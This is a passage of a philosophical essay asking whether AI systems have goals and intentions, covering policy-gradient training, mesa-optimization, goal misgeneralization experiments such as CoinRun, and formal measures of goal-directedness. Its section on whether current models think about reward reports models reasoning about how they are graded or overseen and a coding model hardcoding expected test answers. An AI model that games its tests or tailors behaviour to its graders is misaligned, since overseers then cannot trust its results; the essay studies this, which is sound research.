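Harry Frankfurt and Daniel Dennett require less of an agent. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Frankfurt compares a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs make the same movements because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is doing anything. Frankfurt explains the difference by the fact that the first spider guides its own legs as they move, and he does not appeal to an earlier desire or belief that caused the movement.

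Guiding something doesn't require constant intervention. A driver coasting downhill at a speed he likes may not touch anything, but he is in control of the car because he is ready to brake or steer. For Frankfurt, behaviour is purposive when some mechanism is ready to correct it if something interferes. It is an action only if the creature itself guides it. The widening of a person's pupils in the dark is purposive, but it isn't an action because the person doesn't guide it.

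The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action places the spider's activity above involuntary behaviour and below intentional action. A machine that resembled the spider would therefore have a goal in a minimal sense, but showing that it had intentions would take a further argument. To resemble the spider, the machine would have to correct its own behaviour as it went along, and the system as a whole would have to do the correcting. The thermostat corrects for disturbances, so Frankfurt's theory comes closer to including it than Anscombe's, Davidson's or Bratman's. But the thermostat is probably more like the pupil than the spider, since it is only a correcting mechanism, with no larger creature to do the guiding.

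According to Dennett, we can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, from what its makers designed it to do, or by treating it as an agent that has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. He calls the last approach the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer can't work through its circuits or its program, but she can predict its moves quite well by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" (quoted in List 2024, *Can AI systems have free will?*), and on his view a thing needs only to meet this definition to have a goal.

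Many philosophers object that this makes a system's goals depend on who is interpreting it. List suggests a more realist version, in which the success of the intentional stance is evidence that a system really is an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. He therefore needs a separate account of what agency is. He defines a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states. He concludes that we have good reasons to ascribe both to many AI systems, though he acknowledges that others dispute this.

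On Dennett's view, a machine needs only the right pattern of behaviour to have intentions. Whether a thermostat qualifies is a matter of degree. We can predict its behaviour by saying it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but a one-line description of how it works predicts that behaviour just as well, so attributing a desire to it adds almost nothing. Dennett saw no sharp line between a thermostat and a creature with a detailed representation of the world.

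The table sets out what each theory would require of a machine.

| Theory | Represented goal | Goal must cause or guide behaviour | Stability over time | Self-knowledge | Does the thermostat qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | Yes, as an answer to "Why?" | Not as an ordinary cause | No | Yes | No |
| Davidson (1963) | Yes, with a belief about the means | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bratman | Yes, as part of a plan | Yes | Yes | No | No |
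| Frankfurt | No | Yes, through the creature's own guidance | No | No | Probably not |
| Dennett | No, a predictive pattern is enough | No | Only as far as prediction requires | No | Barely, if at all |

### Are there achievements outside intentional action?

If achievements didn't have to be intentional at all, it would matter much less which theory was correct. Navarro gives two arguments that only intentional actions and their intended effects can be achievements. First, an agent's goals determine what counts as success, and without this restriction we would have to say that everyone is constantly succeeding at countless things they have never noticed. Second, a person's abilities are dispositions at her disposal. Her heart pumps blood very reliably, but pumping blood isn't one of *her* abilities, and neither is a nervous tic.

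Duncan Pritchard, whose view of knowledge Navarro is criticizing, suggested a weaker rule, on which an achievement need only be intentional under *some* description. In one of his cases, an archer picks a target at random and hits it skilfully, unaware that force fields protect all the other targets. On the weaker rule, hitting the only unprotected target counts as his achievement, because he intentionally hit *a* target. Navarro replies that this credits the archer with something he had no idea he was doing. His achievement was hitting the target he chose, and it was luck that this target was the only unprotected one.

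Navarro treats a sprinter's exact time in the same way. When Usain Bolt ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds in 2009, he achieved a world record, and 9.58 precisely describes that achievement. He did not achieve running in exactly 9.58 seconds rather than 9.57, because that would have required him to aim at that time. Hurka's amateur golfer falls short for a similar reason.

An earlier paper, Morton's *Accomplishing Accomplishment* (2011), argues that people can accomplish things through unintentional actions, which poses a challenge to Navarro's rule. Someone might deliberately bang her knee so that the reflex kicks a button, or discourage a bore by yawning. Morton says his own intuitions about such cases are unclear, and he thinks a better example is someone who sets up a situation in which he will involuntarily let slip a secret about a friend. Navarro's rule can probably accommodate all of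 these except an unplanned yawn, because in the other cases the result is an *intended effect* of an intentional action, even if an involuntary movement comes in between. Morton also holds that the agent must be aiming at the result, so neither would credit a system with achieving something it was not aiming at in any sense.

Navarro means something fairly undemanding by "aiming", since the agent need not plan in advance or represent the goal explicitly. But he explains intention in two ways that don't fit together well. In one passage, an agent's aim is what she would say she was trying to do if someone asked her. In another, intention is almost as simple as the purposiveness of Frankfurt's spider, which can't answer questions about its aims. The two accounts usually agree about people, but they might disagree about AI systems. A Go program that cannot describe its aims might have intentions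 only on the second account, while a system trained to produce plausible answers might have them only on the first.

### Which theory fits Hurka?

Anscombe's requirement that an agent know without observation what she is doing seems too strong for Hurka's account of achievement. He allows that animals can intentionally affect their immediate surroundings, and his conditions for achievement don't include this knowledge. Morton gives a further reason to drop the requirement. A revolutionary may believe for years that she is failing and only later turn out to have brought down a despot, and it would be odd to deny that she accomplished this. But she still knows what she is trying to do, so the example counts more against requiring knowledge of success than against requiring any self-knowledge.

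Dennett's theory looks too weak, at least without List's realist amendment. For Hurka, the goal starts in the agent's mind. If having a goal meant only being predictable as if one had it, there would be no separate state of mind for the world to match.

Davidson's theory fits much better, partly because of Hurka's competence condition. An agent who chooses a means because of its chance of success already meets most of Davidson's requirements, since she favours an outcome, believes her action is a way to get it, and acts for that reason. On the weaker reading of Hurka's first condition, the spider may count as actively pursuing a goal, but like the thermostat, it achieves nothing in the full sense unless it chooses its means this way.

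Hurka's argument that knowledge is not an achievement also suggests that he thinks intention requires more than Frankfurt's purposiveness. Navarro agrees with Hurka that achievement requires intention, but uses this premise to defend the view that knowledge is a kind of achievement. He can do this because his notion of intention is undemanding enough to cover someone who looks across a field and comes to believe that there is a barn in it. Hurka's argument depends on denying that we form such beliefs intentionally, so it would be much weaker if he accepted Navarro's notion. Morton also denies that knowledge is an accomplishment, pointing out that someone may want to know as little as possible about a neighbour's love affairs and learn about them anyway.

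Bratman's theory fits Hurka's account of larger achievements, which need the kind of overall plan that Bratman's intentions provide. But a tennis player who reaches a ball by instinct and volleys it into the corner has surely achieved something without a plan, so not every achievement requires a Bratman-style intention.

It is much harder to do without a lasting intention when a goal has many others beneath it. Hurka counts an agent's means across time only if she has kept the same goal throughout. Davidson's early theory does not require her to keep it, since a desire and a belief can cause an action and then disappear. An agent that formed a new desire and a new belief at every step, and kept nothing from one step to the next, could still achieve things. But if none of its goals served another, each achievement would be worth one unit on Hurka's simplest measure, and a thousand achievements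 would be worth a thousand units, however impressive the finished product.

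## Is the objective a system was trained on the goal it pursues?

An agent with a goal favours some outcome. The Go program was optimized for winning, but being optimized for an outcome is not enough to make a system favour it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap. Someone searched through possible designs for one that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself runs no search and pursues nothing. The paper concludes that every AI system has a purpose, because its makers optimized it for something, but that whether the system itself optimizes for anything is a further question. For reinforcement learning, the answer depends on what a reward does to a network.

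### One update, step by step

Policy-gradient methods are a large family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that adjust the policy directly. In the simplest, known as REINFORCE, the network receives a description $s$ of its situation and outputs a probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for each action $a$. The software draws an action at random according to these probabilities. The environment returns a reward $R$, and the training procedure changes the parameters $\theta$:

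$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta+\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction in which a small parameter change most increases the chosen action's probability. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a fixed number that keeps the steps small. The reward scales the step, and a negative reward reverses it.

Suppose a policy has one parameter and two actions, left and right, and goes right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. It starts at $\theta=0$, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability of going right is one minus the probability of going right, which is also 0.5. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5, and suppose the software randomly draws "right". The update to $\theta$ then depends on the reward.

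| Reward for going right | Change in θ | New probability of going right |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.25 | 0.438 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | +0.25 | 0.562 |
| 10 | +2.5 | 0.924 |

If the software draws "right" a second time and the reward is again 1, the probability rises from 0.562 to 0.615.

The reward enters only as a multiplier in the training software. The policy takes in $s$ and outputs two probabilities, and it need never receive or represent the reward. After a reward of 1, the policy consists of the number 0.25, and it would be the same policy if an engineer had typed that number in. The update doesn't compare the two actions, and it would have been the same if going left would have given a higher reward. The procedure makes the action with the higher reward more likely only over many draws.

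In practice, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. It then scales each update to the policy by how far the outcome exceeded that estimate. If the estimate was 0.8 and the reward was 1, the multiplier is about 0.2. The critic therefore represents something about reward, but the policy can run without it once training ends. Updates of this kind now shape systems much more capable than game players. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, partly because software can check many answers automatically.

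The formula doesn't prevent a policy from representing its reward. If the score appears on the screen, for instance, it is part of $s$. Other algorithms connect the policy to reward more directly. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games by storing estimates of the future reward from each action and choosing the action with the highest estimate.

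### Reward and the thing rewarded

The claim that a system pursues its training objective could mean that it pursues the reward itself or the outcome the engineers gave the reward for. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that policy-gradient training will not usually produce a "reward optimizer", an agent that mainly pursues reward. Such an agent would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

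Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press causes an update that strengthens the computations that got the trash into the bin, such as recognizing trash and moving towards it. Later the robot works out that the button causes these updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again, but Turner sees no reason why it should want that, since its training has reinforced dealing with trash but never thinking about updates.

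Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward, so engineers should not assume that the agents they select will want reward. If the exit is the only red thing in a maze, an agent that heads for red things will score as well as one that wants reward. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will arrive at the policy with the most reward, but they assume much more exploration than any real agent could do, since a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

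The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Turner that once a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, and gradient descent should come to favour that policy. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model that learns from human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what the raters will like. Steven Byrnes pointed out that an agent might come to want task completion early on, while task completion and reward still go together. Richard Ngo added that incomplete exploration could then leave it with goals other than reward. Byrnes also suggested weakening Turner's conclusion to the claim that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

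The weaker conclusion is enough to show that we cannot infer a system's goal from its training objective. Christiano may be right that very capable systems will tend to seek reward, but we would have to check that prediction for each system. Even if it held, it would not support the inference as people usually intend it, because a Go program that pursued reward rather than winning would not have the goal its makers had in mind.

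The answer also depends on the kind of algorithm. The question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites an argument by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* proposes a compromise, which separates the states that an agent's actions aim at from the metric by which it learns what to aim at. It agrees with Turner that agents don't typically aim at reward as such, but argues that reward is still the metric. A frozen agent no longer uses the metric. But an agent that keeps learning while it acts has to balance pursuing what it already aims at against looking for something more rewarding, and the essay argues that we can't explain this trade-off unless the agent is optimizing for reward in some sense. If so, there is a stronger case that a system pursues its training objective when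 it goes on learning in use than when it is frozen, as a Go program may be.

### Learned optimizers and the case of evolution

Chris van Merwijk, who wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimization with Hubinger and others, commented that Turner's basic point was already in it. Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The training procedure, which searches through possible parameters, is the *base optimizer*. If the network it finds also works by searching, that network is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is Greek for "below", the opposite of "meta"). Its *mesa-objective* is whatever it uses to choose between options.

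The goal a system pursues can differ from the objective it was trained on. Suppose engineers reward an agent for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. In a new maze the doors are blue and some other objects are red. The agent may go to the blue doors, or it may go just as skilfully to the red objects, because both policies would have earned full reward in training. Hubinger and colleagues note that training need not produce an optimizer at all. Many networks, such as image classifiers, probably only map inputs to outputs, so it would be a mistake to ask for their mesa-objective, the objective a learned optimizer pursues. An observer can always invent an objective that fits a system's behaviour, such as "behave like a bottle cap" for a bottle cap, but we learn nothing about the system by doing so.

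The usual comparison is between training and evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet animals seek food and mates, and only humans know what genes are. Hubinger and colleagues note that humans often do badly by evolution's standard when they follow their own goals, for instance by deciding not to have children. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* why learners might acquire such substitute goals. A substitute can be simpler than the real objective, and its feedback can be more frequent. Animals eat far more often than they gain grandchildren, for example. The paper also cites earlier findings that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more of the true reward when engineers train them on a substitute.

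Evolution acted on genomes, which build brains that then learn for themselves, while gradient descent directly changes the parameters that produce the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison between evolution and neural network training only as an evocative analogy and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Christiano thinks it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because a lot happens in human brains besides a search for rewarding policies. The comparison does refute the general principle that selecting for X yields pursuers of X, because it supplies a counterexample, but it doesn't show how often the principle fails in machine learning.

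### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues produced such failures deliberately. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. They trained the agent with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent avoided hazards as well as before but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

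The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The training levels caused it, since the agent did much better at going for the coin when 2% of them had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough to make the agent seek coins anywhere.

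Saying that the original agent "ignored the coin" is slightly too strong. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident, and their agent hit it somewhat more often than that. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that a small advantage of its own standard agent may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

In the main experiment, "go right" and "get the coin" earned exactly the same reward in training, so one could fairly say that the engineers trained the agent on both equally and that it does pursue one of the things it was trained on. But then the reward function does not fix the goal, and something else must explain why the agent learned one and not the other. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and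 a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward could not have favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from how the network learns. In a third experiment, the reward was a piece of cheese in a maze, and training did distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the upper right corner, because the cheese moved around within a region of that corner. The agent still partly relied on location until that region was quite large.

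In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. Anyone watching it in training would have said that it collected keys *in order to* open chests, and on Hurka's measure this would have made the chests worth more as achievements. That explanation would have been wrong, because the test shows that the agent collected keys whether or not they led to chests.

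### What the coin experiment leaves open

The CoinRun agent may still have pursued a goal. It avoided dangers it had never seen and reliably got to the same kind of place, so it is natural to say that it wanted to reach the end. If that was its goal, then on Hurka's account it succeeded whenever it reached the end, and its low score shows only that it failed at the engineers' goal.

The evidence that Langosco and colleagues' agent had a goal is much weaker than the evidence that it did not have the intended one. They say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The agent also had no memory and saw one frame at a time, so only its fixed parameters and the state of the game carried over from moment to moment. It could have a standing tendency to head right, but it could not settle on a goal at the start of a level and keep to it. That tendency might be enough for active pursuit on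 the weaker reading of Hurka's first condition, but not on the stronger one.

The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. It gave much higher values to the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value to positions just short of the wall, but another part of the system made the agent keep running right, and it passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. On a theory like Davidson's, what the critic rates highly cannot be the agent's goal, since the critic does not control what the agent does in the test.

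### Do current models think about their reward?

The CoinRun agent was a small network trained only on the game. A language model begins reinforcement learning after it has been trained on a large amount of text, some of it about rewards, graders and AI training. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. It weakens his argument because, if the model can already reason about reward when reinforcement learning starts, the updates can strengthen that reasoning too.

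In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied o3 and newer OpenAI models. They found that during some reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, the models reasoned more about how the environment was rewarding, grading or overseeing them. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. So although a policy need not represent its reward, some current policies do seem to represent that they are being scored.

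An AI system may reason about its score without pursuing it. A student may think about the examiner because she wants the grade, because she wants to pass and become a doctor, or because years of exams have made it a habit. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that one model's reasoning about reward has so many layers of guessing what others want it to think that it permits nearly any interpretation. Behaviour can be just as ambiguous. A coding model that writes the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem may want a high score, or it may have learned a shortcut that used to work.

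A better test would change what the model believes about its reward and see whether its behaviour follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) develops a method along these lines, and uses the CoinRun agent to introduce the problem. The post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* argues that Opus, one of Anthropic's models, is almost impossible to sway with considerations that would change the behaviour of something pursuing a goal such as satisfying the user, and that it seems instead to obey "an overpowering urge". A researcher replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, citing the work on contrastive beliefs, and said that the case is clearest for OpenAI's models. Both could be right about different models. If the reply is correct, beliefs about what will earn reward guide what those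 models do, a condition the CoinRun agent did not meet. It would still be unclear whether they want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### From a function to a goal

We could say that training at least gives a system a function. On one mainstream theory in the philosophy of biology, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it, so the heart's function is to pump blood. Butlin extends this to learning. Training preserves the combinations of parameters that have the right effects, and producing those effects becomes their function. AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, has the function of labelling them correctly, which it can do well or badly. But a system can have a function without pursuing a goal, as the heart and AlexNet do.

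A system's function can also differ from its goal. The CoinRun agent's parameters persisted because they led to contact with the coin, so collecting the coin is plausibly their function. When the agent runs past a coin, it fails to perform that function, though it may be achieving a goal of its own. Similarly, a couple who use contraception can achieve their goal in having sex without fulfilling its reproductive function.

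Butlin argues that for a system with a function to have a goal, it must also have a particular kind of learning history, in which feedback reflects how each output affects what the system encounters next and how much reward it goes on to earn. He does not intend this as an account of what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. Hurka needs something closer to that, as his example of the amateur golfer shows. So besides having this history, the system must currently be in a state that favours some outcome. That state must guide the actions of the system as a whole, and must do so *because* those actions are likely to bring the outcome about. The system should also pass Anscombe's test, by changing what it does when it learns that its means no longer work. The agent that collected useless keys fails this test for the goal of opening chests, whatever its training rewarded. The stronger reading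 also requires the system to represent the outcome, settle on it and plan from it.

The internal search that Hubinger and colleagues describe would provide much of this, because a system that searches for plans by their score on an explicit objective chooses them for what they lead to. Such a search may not be the only way, since most human action probably doesn't involve one. None of these additions involves the training objective, so a system could have them for an outcome that its makers never rewarded. The porting agent, for instance, might acquire the goal of finishing the port.

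## Can formal measures tell whether a system has a goal?

Since training does not settle which goal a system pursues, or whether it pursues one, researchers have looked for tests of the system itself. Most start from behaviour. Two score how well a supposed goal predicts what the system does, and another depends on whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Other researchers define intention directly, for an agent whose beliefs and preferences we already know.

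### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

On Dennett's view, we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.)

To calculate it, a researcher first picks a candidate goal, in the form of a utility function $\mathcal{U}$ that gives each outcome a number. For a mouse in a maze, she might give 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. She then builds model policies that pursue this goal with varying strictness. For each average utility that some policy could earn, she takes the policy that earns exactly that much and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the model assumes as little as it can beyond the pursuit of the goal to that degree. When there is only one decision,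 the model policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}\mid d,s]\right)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}\mid d',s]\right)},$$

where $s$ is what the system observes, $d$ is an action and $\beta$ is the strictness. At $\beta=0$ the policy chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, it puts more and more of its probability on the actions with the highest expected utility.

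Finally, she compares every model policy with the system's behaviour and keeps the one that predicts it best. The score is how far this prediction beats chance:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi\in M_{\mathcal{U}}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\hat\pi(d_i\mid s_i)-\log\frac{1}{k_i}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's own policy and $M_{\mathcal{U}}$ is the set of model policies. The sum runs over the system's $n$ decisions. At decision $i$ the system has information $s_i$ and takes action $d_i$ from $k_i$ options. A model policy scores well if it gives high probability to the actions the system takes, and the last term subtracts the score of a random guess.

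Suppose a system has two actions and only one reaches the goal. Each model policy is then a probability $q$ of choosing that action. The table shows how much better than chance four model policies predict three systems, which choose the successful action 50%, 90% and 100% of the time. The figures are in bits (base-2 logarithms).

| Model policy | System at 50% | System at 90% | System at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
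| $q=0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $q=0.7$ | −0.13 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| $q=0.9$ | −0.74 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| $q=1$ | −∞ | −∞ | 1 |

The best prediction comes from the model policy that matches the system, so the three systems score 0, about 0.53 and 1. For the 90% system the sum is $0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1+1\approx 0.53$. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 (0.28 bits) for a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time and 0.69 (1 bit) for one that always does.

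MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utilities by a constant does not change the score, and that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect. But a system that always avoids the goal scores 1 bit, the same as one that always reaches it, because both are equally easy to predict. They note that researchers could make the score negative for systems that avoid the goal.

A thermostat also scores well. Suppose that it decides every ten minutes whether the heating should be on, and that the utility function gives 1 whenever the room's temperature then moves towards 20 degrees. In a cold room only heating does this, and in a warm room only leaving the heating off does. A thermostat that is always right scores 1 bit per decision, the most that anything can score with two options, and one that makes a mistake once in a hundred decisions scores about 0.92. (If people can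 change the setting, the utility function has to depend on the setting too. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about systems that take instructions.)

MEG adds up the scores for all of a system's decisions, so the perfect thermostat scores 144 bits a day. A Go program that chose among 200 legal moves 100 times in a game could score at most $100\times\log_2 200\approx 764$ bits for that game, and the thermostat would pass this total on its sixth day. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a larger decision problem offers more opportunities to see evidence of a goal. The total therefore measures the evidence that the system is not acting at random, rather than the sophistication of its goal. Expressing the score as a share of the maximum would not solve this problem, since the thermostat would then score 100%.

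### Which goal does the score pick out?

Researchers often do not know which goal to test. They can then use a small neural network as the utility function and adjust it until it predicts the system's behavior as well as possible. MacDermott and colleagues tried both methods in CliffWorld, a simulated grid where the agent must reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge.

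The first experiment used policies that were optimal except for a certain share of random moves. With 10% random moves, the policy scored 2.4 (in natural-log units) for the reward it was built to earn and 26.1 for the utility function that the network found. With 60%, the scores were 0.04 and 1.0. Both scores fell as the policies became more random, as one would hope, but the reward that defined each policy predicted it much less well than a utility function fitted afterwards.

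In a second experiment they used optimal policies and enlarged the goal. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, while the fitted score stayed between about 32 and 35. They explain that the best policy goes to the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of just those squares predicts it better. For the same reason, a walker who wants to reach the coast and takes the shortest road would score higher for wanting to reach the beach where that road ends than for wanting to reach the coast. But that beach isn't the walker's goal, just as the spot where the ball stops isn't the goal of Hurka's amateur golfer.

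MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, and we allow any utility function over either, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the distant outcome. For example, if an assistant's bookings can please a retiring colleague only through the party, the assistant must score at least as high for the party as for the colleague's pleasure. We therefore can't tell from the score whether the party was a means, which we would need to know to apply Hurka's measure of relative generality.

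The score also depends on which variables the researcher considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. If the researcher leaves out what the system really pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores because an early difference takes them to different parts of the environment. The researcher can't calculate the score from observation alone, because she has to be able to run other policies in the same environment.

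### Comparing a goal with a rule, and changing the world

MEG compares the goal hypothesis only with random behaviour, so it doesn't address Dennett's doubt about the thermostat, which is that a one-line rule predicts its behaviour just as well as a goal does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goals with rules. It describes a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs by some rule, or as an agent, which mostly takes the best action for some goal. Each description starts with a prior probability of one half, which is updated on the system's behaviour using Bayes' rule. In the paper's simulated grid, a triangle moves among four coloured balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was a device was almost 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. A triangle that took 66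 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent. One that followed the walls counted as a device, even though an onlooker might say it wanted to avoid the balloons. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, as Dennett does. They think AlphaGo's policy network clearly invites talk of goals, even without any search, because its rule is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights and its goal takes a few words to state.

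That reasoning makes agency depend on how hard the rule is to write down. If someone stored AlphaGo's replies to a vast number of positions in a table, and a simple program looked them up, the test would count that program as an agent too, because the table is enormous and the goal of winning is still short to state. But the program doesn't choose a move because of what the move leads to. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the most useful description, but Hurka needs to know whether the system is in a certain state.

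Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe might then count as an agent trying to stop the water. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock fails because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. In their main example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. Going right therefore finds the cheese with a probability of $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$, and going left with a probability of 0.30. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change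 and is trying to get the cheese will go left.

"Discovering Agents" describes a further experiment to separate ends from means. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice once getting the cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. This is close to Anscombe's test for doing one thing in order that another will happen, and it would have shown that the key-collecting agent was not collecting keys to open the chests.

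A thermostat that has already been built fails the test, since it would keep sending the same signals if the heater began to cool the room. A reinforcement-learning policy with frozen parameters generally fails too. Kenton and colleagues say both count as agents if we include the process that created them, because the designers would have built a different thermostat for a cooling device, and training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from this process. Including the process may be right for estimating danger. It doesn't help Hurka much, because if beating Lee Sedol is any machine's achievement, it has to be the achievement of the program that played him.

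However, a system with frozen parameters may still be able to adapt. Kenton and colleagues note that we can easily tell a person that her actions now have different consequences. A system that could take in the same information as part of its input and act on it would seem to pass the test for the same reason, even if its parameters never change.

The test has two other weaknesses. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the researcher has to label some variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as "mechanisms", and that the same mouse counts as an agent only if the diagram includes these labels. The result also changes with the diagram's level of detail. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system made up of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts their reward. A detailed diagram of this system contains two agents, the actor, which follows the critic's advice,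 and the critic, which tries to give accurate advice, while a coarser diagram contains only one agent, which tries to influence the reward.

### Defining intention

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention for an agent whose mental states we already know. It represents those states as probabilities over the ways the world might work and a utility for each complete outcome, which together determine the expected utility of any action. Under this definition, an agent intended an action if she performed it, could have done something else, and had no alternative with a higher expected utility.

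Intending an outcome is more complicated. Roughly, she intends an outcome if she would not have acted as she did had her action made no difference to it. To make this precise, they imagine that some outcomes will turn out just as they would after $a$, whatever she does. She intends to affect an outcome by doing $a$ if it belongs to a set of outcomes $O$ for which

$$\mathrm{EU}(a)\;\le\;\max_{a'\in \mathrm{REF}(a)}\mathrm{EU}\left(a'\text{, with } O \text{ fixed as } a \text{ would leave it}\right),$$

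and no smaller part of $O$ satisfies this inequality. $\mathrm{REF}(a)$ contains the alternatives used for comparison, often just doing nothing. In other words, if everything in $O$ were already taken care of, she would have no reason left to do $a$. She intends to *bring about* a particular result if she intends to affect that outcome, thinks the result possible, and likes it at least as much as the other results she thinks possible. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend this.

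They illustrate the definition with Louis, who plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. In one version, Louis values only Rufus's death, and in another he values both deaths equally. The table gives his utility in each case, ignoring the risk of prison.

| | He values only Rufus's death (100) | He values each death (50 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Plants the bomb, and both die | 100 | 100 |
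| Does nothing, but Rufus dies anyway | 100 | 50 |
| Does nothing, but Sibella dies anyway | 0 | 50 |
| Does nothing, but both die anyway | 100 | 100 |

In the first version, Louis has no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus is going to die anyway, but he still has a reason to plant it if only Sibella is. So he intends to kill Rufus and foresees Sibella's death as a side effect. In the second version, he would plant the bomb unless both deaths were already certain, so he intends both. A simpler definition that considered one death at a time would wrongly imply that he intended neither.

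We could apply the same reasoning to a machine. When the party assistant orders food, it may predict that the guests will eat and the caterer will make a profit. Suppose it would order nothing if the guests already had food, but would still order if the caterer's profit were already certain. Then it intends to feed the guests, and the profit is a side effect.

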